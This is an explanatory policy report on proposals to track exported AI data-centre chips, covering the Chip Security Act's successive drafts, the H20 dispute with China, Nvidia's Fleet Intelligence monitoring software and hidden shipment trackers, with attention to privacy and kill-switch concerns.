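An expiring licence avoids the worst danger of a stop command, because a thief with the signing key could not use it to shut anyone down. But the chips would depend on a steady supply of new licences. If a million chips each needed one every week, the regulator would have to sign 52 million a year, or about 1.7 every second. The licensing key would be in almost constant use, so it would be harder to protect than a firmware key, which a maker uses only occasionally and can lock away in between. An attacker could also disable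 the licensing service without stealing the key. If the service stayed down for a week, every chip's licence would expire, including those of owners who had done nothing wrong.

Longer licences and multiple signatures would reduce these risks, but neither fully answers Reber's objection, because the mechanism is meant to let a decision made elsewhere override the owner's safeguards. Governments might accept that danger for chips in a few very large AI data centres, where a shutdown would mostly cost money. Accepting it for chips in medical or air-traffic systems that have no independent backup would be reckless.

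### China's complaint about the H20

The other common objection is about trust, and the best-known case is the dispute over Nvidia's H20. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News. In the statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already "mature".

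The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

That August, CPO Magazine found no public evidence for the allegation. The lawmakers' demands suggest, if anything, that the chips did not yet have a tracking function, since there would be little reason to legislate for one that existed. The tracking claim does have a basis, because engineers had said tracking was possible. James Petrie, then at the Future of Life Institute, had told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's chips already had the necessary key and communications hardware, so a firmware update could add location checks. He was describing something Nvidia could build, which does not show that any H20 was reporting its position, still less that anyone could switch one off.

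By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A fuller version of the story, Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), adds that the notices were not an outright ban. In some of them, the authorities asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip and whether they had found security problems in it.

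Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal, because the authorities told companies not to buy them, and that Nvidia stopped making the chip. It had earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024.

### Do suspicions cost sellers customers?

At first sight, the H20 case seems to strongly support the trust argument. Nvidia lost a very large market on stated security grounds, even though Congress had only discussed tracking and the company denied that its chips could do it. If suspicion alone can lead to such a loss, a legal requirement for tracking might lead to a greater one.

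Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20. The Chip Security Act was not introduced until eight months later, which suggests that something other than the bill prompted the push. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was motivated both by fear of tracking and remote shutdown and by a desire to build up China's own chip industry. China had also restricted Tesla cars and iPhones in some sensitive places.

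By mid-May 2026, about five months after President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China, Chinese companies had not bought any, according to Brookings. Brookings gives four reasons: China wants to develop its own chips, expects Washington to reverse its policy again, thinks it can manage without American hardware, and cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about having the best models. Tracking is not among them. The second reason does involve distrust, but of US export policy, which had banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

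Chinese companies seem to have been less worried. Industry analysts told Bloomberg that they still wanted the H20, and buyers' willingness to break the law and pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips suggests the same. The H20 dispute is therefore better evidence that a government can use a tracking proposal to justify a decision it already favoured than that tracking drives customers away. Better engineering would not have prevented the dispute, because Beijing acted without showing that the chip had a flaw.

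Buyers in friendly countries matter more to the argument because the Chip Security Act's supporters want to keep them as customers. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". He says that some countries are looking to replace American software and that others have banned government use of certain American products. He argues that a mandate would feed allies' fears about the security of American technology, which he calls unfounded. A mandate may have that effect, but it is hard to measure.

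The Action Fund replies that if the United States can't tell where chips go, officials will respond to smuggling by restricting sales to whole regions, which also pushes buyers towards China. The November 2026 licence rule for Malaysia and four other countries gives this reply some support. But verification would help buyers in such countries only if Washington relaxed its restrictions in return, and the Fund cannot promise that.

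Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies may provide better evidence. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia announced the change, so some customers evidently tolerate it. Even a Chinese technology report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), warned readers not to mistake the software for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. The trust argument will look much stronger if many cloud companies now turn to Huawei, but if they stay, it may only be because they need Nvidia's chips too much to leave.

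## What would the Chip Security Act require, and how has its text changed?

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require an anti-smuggling safeguard for advanced AI chips sold abroad. In the latest public text, from June 2026, that safeguard could be a location ping, an inspection or a company's formal statement that it still has all its chips. The first version, from May 2025, required location checks and left open the possibility of usage logging and remote disabling. Later versions dropped the most open-ended language and added clauses on kill switches, which mean that the Act does not require a kill switch but do not forbid one. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill but had not released the final wording.

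### Four versions in just over a year

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Including Huizenga, the sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

In August 2025 Huizenga drafted the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have added a revised version of the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so members often try to attach other bills to it. The Chip Security Act did not become law that year, and it was still a separate bill when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved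 it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Huizenga then offered a much longer version for the next defence bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The table compares the four versions. The March column draws on clauses that Rehman quotes from the committee's text and on a summary in *Action Alert* (2026), which FDD Action, an advocacy group supporting the bill, published the day before the vote.

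| | May 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the safeguard must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Ways to comply | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company certifications, pings or others | Audits, pings or others | Audits, company attestations, pings or others |
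| Reports of possible diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Act does not require them | Clause on chip functionality | Act does not direct Commerce to require them |

The change in the second row matters most for privacy. The first two versions called for determining where a chip was, while the later ones call for determining whether it has gone somewhere forbidden. That takes much less information, and far from China a single landmark server could often provide it. The newer wording therefore permits a less intrusive system but doesn't require Commerce to choose one.

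### What the 2025 bill left open

The 2025 bill had two stages. In the first, Commerce had 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Licence holders also had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with.

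The bill's second stage required Commerce to assess, within a year, which other mechanisms to add. Officials had to examine "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. They also had to examine any other method the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The bill also let these mechanisms serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, so they did not have to be about smuggling.

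If the Secretary decided after these studies that a mechanism was appropriate, Commerce would have had to require it on exported chips within two years. Congress would have received a report but not voted again. A Secretary could therefore have ordered usage logging on every exported AI chip for a diplomatic reason unrelated to diversion. The only privacy instruction for this stage was to "prioritize confidentiality".

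The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the extra mechanisms would verify a chip's work or change its functions, through slower performance or a kill switch. This is a fair description of what the bill would have allowed, but it slightly overstates the bill, which never used the words "kill switch" and would have let the Secretary add no extra mechanisms. The Senate version would also have given the Defense Department a part in the assessment.

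The August draft no longer mentioned workload verification or changing how smuggled chips function. It still let the Secretary pursue any national security or foreign policy objective and required Commerce to mandate any improvement the department identified. The draft was also visibly unfinished. For example, Commerce's report on the assessment was due a year before the assessment.

The June 2026 amendment replaces the open-ended objective with a list: compliance with export law, detecting diversion, monitoring smuggling intermediaries, American technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback. Commerce "may" require improvements but no longer has to. The amendment better protects owners against a Secretary who wants to use the chips for an unrelated purpose.

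Usage logging is still possible. The later assessments must examine "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", which is broad enough to cover workload verification. The amendment also directs Commerce to look for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, which a location check cannot do. However, the main requirement mentions only diversion.

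### Audits, attestations or pings

The June amendment lists three kinds of safeguard and allows Commerce to accept others:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be.
- Periodic attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for. These are statements by people, unlike the signed messages from chips that engineers call attestation.
- Timed pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
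- Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The company making an attestation must normally have its headquarters in the United States or be a subsidiary of one that does. It must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce can accept another company it considers reliable, but the conditions that follow mention only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it isn't clear what a foreign company would have to prove.

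Two neighbouring data centres could face very different demands under the Act. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each install 5,000 new Nvidia chips in Johor. Microsoft could report every few months that it still had all of its chips, without needing inspections or pings from a landmark server. The Malaysian company might have to accept pings or audits. The Act would not cover a hospital in Osaka that bought gaming cards for its workstations.

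As Rehman points out, Commerce would choose the method, not the owner, and the June amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. This could protect privacy if Commerce used pings only where smuggling is a serious problem. It could also subject foreign companies to more intrusive checks than their American competitors face.

Several phrases limit what Commerce could demand at first. The safeguard has to use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which would rule out designs that need years of development, such as FlexHEG. The committee's text called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text ties the requirement to recommendations that Commerce would make. If Commerce recommended only inventories, its rule could probably require only inventories.

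The June version is also slower. If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce's first report would be due on 29 July 2027, its proposed rule on 27 September and its final rule on 31 December 2027. With the same enactment date, the 2025 bill would have required location verification by 29 June 2027. Under the June text, the first assessment of later improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and a requirement based on it could come as late as the end of 2030.

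Rehman thinks these periods are far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. The periods are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. Some of the extra time would go to consultation, including with privacy and cybersecurity experts. But the proposed and final rules would be only about three months apart, which leaves little time for the public to comment and for officials to revise the rule in response.

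Commerce's proposed rule would also have to explain how its requirements apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict the movement of data, and offer flexibility where those laws call for it. The 2025 bill had no such provision. If sending location records to the United States would be illegal, a German data centre might, for example, use a European landmark operator or an audit instead.

### Which chips would the Act cover?

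The 2025 bill defined covered products by export-control number. It covered chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and related items under two numbers ending in ".z", which BIS uses for products that belong to another category but reach the performance of a controlled AI chip. It also covered successors and substantially similar items. Because the definition did not depend on where people used a chip, a powerful enough gaming card could be covered.

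The June amendment uses a similar list but leaves out products that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. It also excludes ordinary central processors and the chips in network switches that mainly route traffic. Commerce must routinely revise the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

These exclusions are firmer than the clauses on kill switches because they are part of the definition. To apply the Act's main requirement to a gaming card, Commerce would first have to argue that the card's maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. That argument might be plausible for some workstation cards that companies also install in servers. The definition also includes "functionally equivalent" items, so a manufacturer could not escape the Act just by renaming a data-centre chip.

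The safeguard requirement seems to apply to a covered chip only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers it after the rule takes effect. A server already running in Kuala Lumpur could therefore continue without a safeguard until its owner moved it to another country or sold it to another user in Malaysia. Commerce could still verify the ownership and location of chips that had left the United States earlier.

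### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

The June amendment has six "rules of construction", which are instructions for interpreting the rest of a law. All six begin with the words "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". They then list the following actions:

1. Require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity.
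2. Mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.
3. Apply the requirements to a company that manufactures chips but does not design them.
4. Require safeguards on products that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres.
5. Limit any other enforcement authority held by Commerce or another federal department.
6. Apply the Act's requirements to covered chips in the United States.

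To direct someone to do something is to order it. Read literally, the first rule means that the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch. It doesn't settle whether the Secretary may choose to require one. Congress could have used stronger wording:

| Wording | Could Commerce require a kill switch? |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the Act *directs* the Secretary to require one | Possibly, if the Act or another law gives Commerce the choice |
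| Nothing in the Act *authorises* the Secretary to require one | Only if another law allows it |
| The Secretary *may not* require one under any law | No, unless Congress changed the law |

The June amendment uses the weakest of these. The August 2025 draft had the same problem, because its clauses began with "construed as requiring". The kill-switch protection also became slightly weaker between the two drafts. In August it covered any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but by June it covered only those that would "meaningfully" undermine it.

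The literal reading matters because the June text elsewhere gives Commerce a choice. Two years after the Act became law, the Secretary could examine expiring licences as one of the "other" methods of preventing unauthorised use, and if the Secretary judged them appropriate, Commerce "may" require them on exported chips. If a chip owner objected that the Act did not direct Commerce to do this, the department could reply that it had chosen to use its discretion.

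The owner would still have some good arguments. The later improvements must be to safeguards meant to detect diversion, and a kill switch does not detect it. By naming kill switches and geofences, Congress would also have shown that it did not expect the Act to produce them. And if "direct" only means "order", some of the other rules would have little effect. The third rule, for example, looks like an exemption for manufacturers such as TSMC, but on this literal reading the Secretary could still apply the requirements to TSMC, which is probably not what the drafters wanted.

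A court might accept those arguments, but it might never hear them, because the amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the general law on challenging federal agencies in court. Commerce's interpretation would then carry a lot of weight. Before requiring an improvement, the department would also have to study effects on performance and new security flaws, consult the public and report to Congress. These steps would make it politically difficult to require a kill switch, but would not rule it out.

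The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is therefore wrong that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action also overstates the rule by saying it "ensures" the required safeguards do not affect how chips function. In an earlier endorsement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said more carefully that location verification can work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". That is right about kill switches and hardware changes, since a ping needs neither, but the claim is about the technology, not about what Commerce may require.

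The fifth rule, though awkwardly worded, is evidently meant to leave Commerce's other powers alone, which is another reason for caution. Even a clear ban on kill switches "under this Act" might not stop the department from requiring one as a condition of an export licence under existing law. Only the strongest of the three wordings would prevent that.

The clause on hardware changes and the clause on chips inside the United States open with the same words but have different practical effects. The hardware clause covers only location mechanisms, so it would not apply to a physical usage meter, though Commerce would still need some basis in the Act to require one.

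Chips in the United States have a stronger protection than the sixth rule, and independent of it, because the main requirement applies only to products exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It does not cover a chip that goes straight from an American seller to a data centre in Ohio. The August draft had the same limit, though it had no rule about domestic chips. Other laws might still give the government powers over those chips.

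### The chip register

The 2025 bill, the August draft and the June amendment would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Such a record would be the central register that some researchers propose.

This weakens another of the Action Fund's assurances, that companies would receive the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion to the authorities. Commerce could set up the system that way, but it could also collect the locations of chips that nobody suspected of being diverted.

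The June amendment narrows what Commerce could study and which products the bill covers, but it widens the group of people who could have to supply information. Under the 2025 text, Commerce could demand information only from holders of an export licence or similar authorisation. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. A company that guards a data centre in Singapore, for example, could have to tell the US government about chips it has never owned.

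The August draft also left the contents of the register unsettled, with a bracketed note that read, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" By June, the text included examples of what Commerce could request, such as essential information about the safeguards and about end users outside the United States, but it still did not define "end-user". For a cloud company, the term might mean only the company itself, or it might include the customers who rent its chips. If it includes them, the register would become a customer list, which would help enforce the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers but would also reveal much more about all the others.

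The clause creating the record also lacks the export limit found in the clauses around it. Commerce may verify the location of products that someone "has exported" or transferred abroad, and may demand information about products on their way to a foreign country. The record clause refers only to "covered integrated circuit products". An official could argue that this includes chips in the United States, especially since the sixth rule stops the Act only from *directing* the Secretary to apply requirements there. However, the Act would not let the official demand the information needed for domestic entries, because its power to demand information covers only exports and foreign transfers.

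The amendment gives the register some protection by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which restricts public disclosure of information collected for export controls. It does not specify how long Commerce may keep an entry or which other agencies may see it. If a chip had three owners in six years, the register could still list all three after the chip was scrapped. A deletion deadline and a ban on using the records for unrelated investigations would be simple additions and would not make missing chips harder to find.

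### What else would Commerce decide?

Much of the Act's effect would depend on choices that Congress would leave to the Secretary:

- **Forbidden destinations.** These would include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and "any other country determined by the Secretary". The amendment gives no test for adding one. If Commerce added Malaysia, a check on a chip in Singapore would have to rule out Johor, which pings cannot reliably do. The department might then demand more precise location data or an inspection.
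- **How to verify a chip.** Apart from the safeguards themselves, Commerce could verify a chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". That could mean a visit or a demand for business records as well as a ping.
- **Later improvements.** Commerce could add mechanisms after the assessments, and would have to "prioritize mitigation" of confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. This makes privacy a priority without setting a minimum level of protection.
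- **Waivers.** Commerce could suspend any requirement, but only after finding that the safeguards put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The August draft required only seven days.

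The 2025 text required a licence holder to report credible information that something was wrong. Under the June text, the final rule may require a report whenever a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination. That threshold is much lower, since a slow connection alone can make a ping fail.

Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and Commerce would decide how long. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and 1% fail a weekly check because of network faults. If it had to report every failure immediately, BIS would receive 100 reports a week from that company. If it could repeat the checks for two weeks and each failure were independent of the last, only about one of the 10,000 chips would fail twice in a row. Real network faults often last longer or affect many chips together, so the reduction would be smaller, but a short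 grace period could still spare many honest owners from being reported.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

Huizenga's June amendment shows what the bill's sponsor wanted, but offering it did not make it law. The main negotiations later centred on the Senate's defence bill. On 15 July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the bill's leaders, would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Beijing condemned the measures within days, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

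By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. In November, Newsroom America still described the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version.

Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include all three bills. They expected to release the text within days.

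Until they do, nobody outside the negotiations knows for certain which clauses have survived. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies could still comply without pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every chip leaving the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Neither description covers whether the kill-switch clause still depends on the word "direct", or whether Commerce would have to delete old entries from its register.

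Of the clauses that caused most concern in 2025, the references to workload verification and to changing how smuggled chips function were gone by August 2025, and the freedom to pursue any foreign policy objective was gone by June 2026. The register and the power to examine "any other method" were still in the text in June 2026, so they are the most likely to cause trouble for owners if the final text follows Huizenga's amendment.

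The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, could increase the pressure to use them. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to Faisal, it also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. As with the November export rule, a ping could not show whether a data centre was complying.

The Act could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The agreement among congressional leaders makes a repeat less likely, but both chambers still have to pass the final bill and the president has to sign it.

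## How is chip tracking spreading without a new law?

Chip tracking is spreading mainly through Nvidia's terms for its customers. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional when Nvidia introduced it a year earlier. US authorities have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. Neither step needed a vote in Congress, and neither comes with the definitions, deadlines and consultation that the Chip Security Act would require.

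### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence runs a small program, called the agent, on each server to read its condition. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, which shows them to the customer on a dashboard. In its 2026 post on the general release, Nvidia says the agent covers the server, its GPUs and the network, and collects only readings about the machine and its state. That would exclude a customer's code, prompts and model weights.

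The agent sends three kinds of data, and Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default timing for each.

| Data | Default timing | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Health readings, such as power, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is | Every minute | When a machine is working, idle or faulty |
| Inventory | Every hour | Which machines and chips the customer has |
| Attestation | Every day | Whether a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered |

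The health readings make Fleet Intelligence a simple form of usage logging as well as a tracking tool. Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to recognise AI training, but they took them every second, so Fleet Intelligence may not match their accuracy with reports sent once a minute. Those reports are still frequent enough to show when a company starts and finishes a big job.

Nvidia's service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. In that time, one server would send 525,600 health reports at the default rate, and a weekly location check would produce 52 results.

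### How well can it locate a chip?

When the software launched, Nvidia told Wccftech that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, explains that the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It is about as accurate as services that guess a user's location from a network address. This may be good enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to find the building it is in.

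Nvidia's *Get nodes overview and states* lists what the service can report about each machine, including its name, its public and private network addresses, the type and number of its GPUs, and whether it is online. The list has no field for a country or coordinates. It does have a field for the "compute zone", a label for a group of machines at the same site, but Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that this label comes from the customer's own agent, so an auditor who relied on it would be trusting information supplied by the customer.

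Attestation is stronger evidence, at least of which chip is sending the data, but Fleet Intelligence supports it only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can collect temperature and workload data from the older H100 and H200, but it can't verify their identity.

Customers can also download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance, because anyone can check that the file came from Fleet Intelligence and hasn't been changed since. The signature doesn't show that a site label is accurate. The reports are still useful to an investigator because they record when each machine joined and left the service, even after its removal, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. If 500 servers disappeared from the service in March, the investigator could ask where they went.

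### Can a customer inspect or refuse it?

In December 2025, Nvidia described the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and promoted it mostly as a way to save energy and find failing parts. The company also said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Customers who install the software have a good deal of control over it. Nvidia's *Usage* gives a command that removes a machine from the service and stops it sending data. Customers can also turn off the health readings, inventory or attestation separately, or have the agent write its data to a local file to see what it collects. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under an open-source licence, so outside experts can also check what data it sends, though the code can't show what Nvidia does with that data afterwards.

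According to Nvidia's documents, the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data. It does not alter the settings of the GPU or the server and can't change how a chip works, so it is not a kill switch. A future version could do more, but customers would have a fair chance of spotting the change in the published code.

These freedoms make sense for a maintenance tool, but smugglers could simply turn off a tool meant to catch them. Tom's Hardware pointed out this weakness when the software launched. A compulsory version would have to remove some of the customer's choices.

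### From optional to compulsory

Nvidia had reportedly begun pressuring some customers before the November announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Providers that refused could presumably still buy chips, but they would lose any advantages of partner status.

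In its 30 November announcement, Nvidia went further, saying it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips, unlike hyperscalers such as Amazon. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", and said it would continue to inspect customers' sites.

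Much about the requirement is still unclear. 凤凰网 noted the next day that Nvidia had not said when it would start, exactly which customers it covered, or whether it applied to equipment they already owned. The last point matters a lot for consent, because a company buying new chips can consider the known conditions first, while one that bought its chips in 2025 would be accepting a condition that did not exist at the time.

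The requirement will also miss many chips. A smuggler could avoid it by buying through a company that is not a neocloud, or by never connecting the servers to the internet. The requirement should work best against a provider that has a legitimate business to protect and is tempted to sell some of its chips on the side.

Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive was due to begin a series of appearances in Congress, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026). Lawmakers were then deciding whether to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. The timing suggests political pressure had some influence, though Nvidia also had other reasons to act, including the new export rule on Chinese customers. If pressure was the reason, officials got part of what the bill was meant to achieve without writing a rule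 that anyone could challenge.

### Did Nvidia privately say that tracking was feasible?

Eighteen days earlier, MIT Technology Review had published an interview with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's tracking requirements. He said they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

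Nvidia did not confirm this or answer the magazine's request for comment. In March, its trade association publicly called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Foster had not asked Nvidia why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

Foster is one witness with a bill to promote, and the conversations he describes left no written record. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia had told Reuters in 2025 that its software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, which is much harder because smugglers would try to defeat it.

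Both positions could be sincere. Nvidia may be able to locate chips for cooperative customers, while other members of the association doubt they could meet a legal mandate covering all their products. But after 30 November, Nvidia itself can't easily argue that checking the location of exported chips is infeasible in general.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

The hidden trackers are an older investigative method. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that US authorities had put them in shipments of AI servers they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Some trackers were in the packaging, and in at least one case some were reportedly inside the servers.

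A tracker of this kind follows a parcel, and Fleet Intelligence follows a working machine.

| | Hidden tracker | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | In transit or storage, even if the chips are off | When the server is running and connected |
| What ends it | A flat battery, or someone finding the device | The customer removing the machine or cutting the connection |
| What it reveals | The parcel's route and stops | Approximate location, identity, condition and how busy the chips are |
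| Who knows about it | The investigators | The customer and Nvidia |
| Whom it affects | Buyers and carriers of selected shipments | A whole class of customers |

A smuggler who finds the tracker can leave it behind in Malaysia and send the servers on to China.

The hidden tracker is worse for civil liberties than Fleet Intelligence in one respect, because the owner doesn't know about it and so can't object. But its use is more limited, since investigators have to choose a particular shipment, normally one they find suspicious, and the tracking stops when the battery dies. Fleet Intelligence operates openly, but it applies to companies that nobody suspects of anything, and it can continue indefinitely.

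### What changes when a contract imposes tracking?

A dominant supplier's customers may agree to terms they would reject if they had a real choice. A Malaysian neocloud that has built its data centre and business around Nvidia's chips can't easily replace them. Its own customers have even less say. A start-up that rents 64 GPUs in Johor has no contract with Nvidia, yet the health readings would show when it was using those GPUs.

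A contract also avoids public rulemaking. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to propose a rule and consult on it, but Nvidia only had to issue a press release. Outsiders had no chance to ask how long Nvidia should keep the records or what should happen to a customer whose chips fail a check.

A failed check does not always mean wrongdoing. In one example in Nvidia's documentation, attestation fails because the software could not get a new random number. A provider whose check failed for that reason might want the right to a second check and an explanation before Nvidia delayed its next order. A regulator might have to offer those protections, but a supplier can usually decide for itself whether to sell to someone.

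Governments may also find the records easier to obtain. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* says that an administrator at the customer must invite another organisation before it can see the customer's data. But Nvidia is an American company and keeps copies in its own cloud, so US officials could go to it instead of the customer, and some customers might never find out. The officials would still be bound by whatever limits the Constitution places on access to company records.

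In the same November announcement, Nvidia said a new team with government experience would work with the intelligence and national security community. This gives customers a good reason to ask for a written promise about who can see their records, although it doesn't mean the team will pass on customers' data.

Nvidia could also easily extend the requirement to customers in the United States. They can already use the same software, and the American cloud company Lambda helped test it. Only Nvidia's own policy limits the requirement to foreign providers, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to extend the Chip Security Act's main requirement to chips in the United States. Nvidia has not announced any such plan. Its biggest American customers buy so many chips that they could probably resist one, but smaller American neoclouds would have less leverage.

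### The case for leaving it to contracts

There are good arguments for Nvidia's approach. A company can correct a bad policy in weeks, while Congress might take years to amend a law. Customers who dislike the policy can at least try to negotiate or buy from AMD, but neither option would get them out of a legal mandate that covered every manufacturer. Nvidia can also start with the part of its business where diversion is most likely and leave other customers alone.

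A neocloud might well install the software even if nobody were smuggling chips, because it benefits the people who run it. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it is free. Nvidia says it uses less than 1% of a server's processor time, and quotes Lambda's chief scientific officer as saying that its alerts catch active failures and early warning signs. That praise comes from Nvidia's own post, but it is plausible, since a faulty GPU can ruin a long training run.

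The software's published code is an advantage over a secret mechanism, and few of the more ambitious designs for on-chip governance have been used as much in practice. But publishing the code is less of a safeguard once the software becomes compulsory, because a customer who objects to something in the code can no longer uninstall the software.

Nvidia could keep most of the benefits while collecting much less data. To check for diversion, an auditor needs to know which chips a company has and roughly where they are, but not how heavily they are used. The software already has separate switches for these functions. If Nvidia required only the inventory and attestation, each server would have to send 25 reports a day instead of 1,465, and customers could decide whether the health readings were worth sharing.

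## How does tracking exported data-centre chips differ from tracking general-purpose hardware?

The main difference is who would be affected. Tracking exported data-centre chips would mostly affect companies and universities that own expensive servers outside the United States, and a check would only have to show roughly where a chip is. Tracking general-purpose hardware would affect the computers people use at home and at work, including those that were never exported. The two use overlapping technology, so the difference depends heavily on how the law defines the chips and what manufacturers build into the ones they sell domestically.

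### The two designs compared

The Chip Security Act is close to the narrower design in this table. Neither the Act nor Nvidia's programme would create the broader design, but some critics fear the narrower one could develop into it.

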